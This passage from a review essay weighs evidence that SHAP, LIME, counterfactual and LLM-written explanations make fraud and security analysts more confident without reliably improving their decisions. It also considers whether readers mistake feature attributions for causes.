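| Payment data | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
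| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described that gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it wasn't. In the second experiment, the score improved accuracy, and explanations only made analysts slower. Showing analysts random features worked as well as showing them real explanations.

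Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment in the second experiment would have been correct about 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore mainly measured lost revenue, counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times its value and a blocked honest purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. With the score alone, analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue and caught 49% of the fraud. With real explanations, they lost between 9.7% and 11.6% of the revenue and caught about 40% of the fraud. These differences were not significant, but they don't suggest that explanations helped.

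The gain in speed came from the score. Analysts passed on 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it, a drop that would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Adding explanations slowed analysts down again, and the slowdown was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

Even so, the analysts felt more confident. They were certain of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They rated the fake explanations as poor, but this didn't change how well they decided. The study had only three analysts, and because the conditions came in a fixed order, practice may have affected both the times and the confidence ratings.

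These experiments could measure the effect of explanations because they included a condition in which participants saw only the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast them with an earlier study in which five anaesthetists did better with explained predictions than with no predictions. That study had no comparable condition, so the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

### More confidence without better decisions

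A larger study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, including real card payments. Participants saw the model's score with either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features.

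No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy or made difficult cases quicker to review, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the best result, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly have been from 20% lower to 70% higher than without an explanation.

The explanations had a clearer effect on confidence. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, and conditional replacement raised them most. Despite its theoretical advantages, conditional replacement mainly made participants more confident without improving their decisions. Participants found explanations clearest when the method drew the value of each absent feature independently, which produces the least realistic combinations.

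Participants' mistakes depended far more on whether the model's score was right than on the explanation. They were much more likely to make a mistake when the score was wrong, which suggests that they largely followed it. Standard tests of explanations, such as removing the top features and checking how the model's output changes, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In its study, twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated security alerts, four with each style of explanation.

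| Style of explanation | Accuracy | Time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short prose | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

In one counterfactual, an alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. That is useful information about the alert itself, and it might have helped just as much if presented as a plain fact. The recommendations also followed a fixed template, so they were probably easier to explain than a real detector's output. No condition showed the alerts without an explanation, although the confidence display came close.

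Rajhans, who works for a security company, also reports that "trust calibration" rose from 54 to 78. But the scale measured how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted it more when it was right. Novices sometimes accepted the prose explanations without questioning them. Rajhans calls the resulting design advice preliminary because the study was small.

### When a language model writes the explanation

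Analysts often find SHAP charts hard to read, so some companies now have a language model turn them into prose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe such a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. A classifier scores each customer using 280 features, and a language model writes a short summary from the ten largest SHAP values. The analyst can then read, for example, that incoming payments have suddenly risen, instead of decoding a variable name and a number.

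The bank's three analysts said the summaries took less effort than the charts. The share of alerts they confirmed as real rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%. But the bank had replaced the rules with a classifier at the same time, so the increase doesn't show that the summaries helped. The analysts who read the summaries also decided which alerts counted as real, so persuasive writing could have raised the figure without any improvement in detection.

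The summaries also contained errors. Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on 20 confirmed cases, and the best scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The most common errors were exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread ratios of incoming to outgoing money. The models made these errors even though they were prompted to use only the evidence provided. An analyst who reads only the summary could not easily spot the errors.

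*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of such summaries, but the readers were language models too. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and summaries based on SHAP didn't improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. When the models had to estimate how far off a forecast was, they were right 42% of the time with the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39% when they also had the summary.

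On another task, the summaries made the models worse at spotting unreliable forecasts based on unusual inputs, because the text made those inputs seem reasonable. If people react the same way, that would be a serious problem for anomaly detection, where every input is supposed to be unusual. Lukassen and colleagues also cite one of the few direct measurements of agreement with a model, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more incorrect recommendations without improving the joint results.

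Security analysts have rated summaries higher when the summaries include more than attributions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a system by Kaneko and colleagues that adds information about network protocols to the prompt. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and more useful for deciding what to do than the model's ordinary output, but these ratings don't measure whether the analysts made better decisions.

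### Explanations as extra work

Explanations take time to check. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports on interviews with 32 security professionals. They sorted through fewer minor alerts than before, but had to evaluate a lot of supporting material for each remaining case. Singh and Mulgund likewise conclude in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that explanations shift mental effort without removing it. Analysts also considered whether they could defend a decision later, so an explanation might be useful as a record even if it doesn't change the decision.

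Gathering evidence may be a better use of AI in alert review than explaining a score. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* presents an assistant that collects information from different systems and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* (2025) suggests which information about an intrusion alert is relevant. Its user study involved non-experts and left tests with real analysts for later.

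There seem to be no controlled experiments with plant operators. The studies of the car manufacturer's experts, who praised Antwarg and colleagues' explanations, and of the managers of the office building in India had no comparison group. The fraud and security experiments can't fill this gap, because their participants only had to decide whether an alert was real, while a plant operator also has to find the broken part.

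### Do readers take attributions for causes?

An operator who mistakes an attribution for a cause may check the wrong part first. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that such mistakes are likely because explanations sound causal. If SHAP shows that being over 55 raised a jobseeker's risk score, a reader may conclude that age itself causes long-term unemployment.

Researchers make this kind of mistake too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several causal misreadings that it says appear in published papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the output by the feature's attribution. This is wrong even about the detector, before anyone applies it to the machine. For the two-sensor reading (0, 3), SHAP with mean replacement gives sensor 2 an attribution of 25, but raising sensor 2 by one unit increases the score by only 19.4.

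Causal wording also appears in work on anomaly detection. Mishra and colleagues write that their method isolates the "causal sensors" behind problems in a blast furnace, although its ranking reflects only changes in the anomaly score. An operator who reads that phrase on a screen could reasonably take it literally.

The best direct evidence comes from outside anomaly detection. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) told participants about Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants then rated how well nine such factors predicted salary, and whether they would advise Tom to act on them.

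Participants who read the explanations were more willing to recommend these actions than those who saw only the prediction. But they didn't consider the factors better predictors, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was fairly small in the first experiment, which had 93 people, and appeared again in the second, which had 271. In the second, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations don't show what causes a higher salary. They were no more willing to recommend the actions than people who had seen only the prediction.

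No comparable experiment seems to exist for anomaly alerts. Engineers know their machines better than most people know the causes of high salaries, which might protect them from mistaking an attribution for a diagnosis, but they have less time to think during an alarm. Researchers could test this with the motor and gearbox example by showing engineers the same attribution for both machines, telling them which part heats the other in each, and asking which part they would inspect first. Engineers who chose the gearbox both times would be treating the attribution as a diagnosis.
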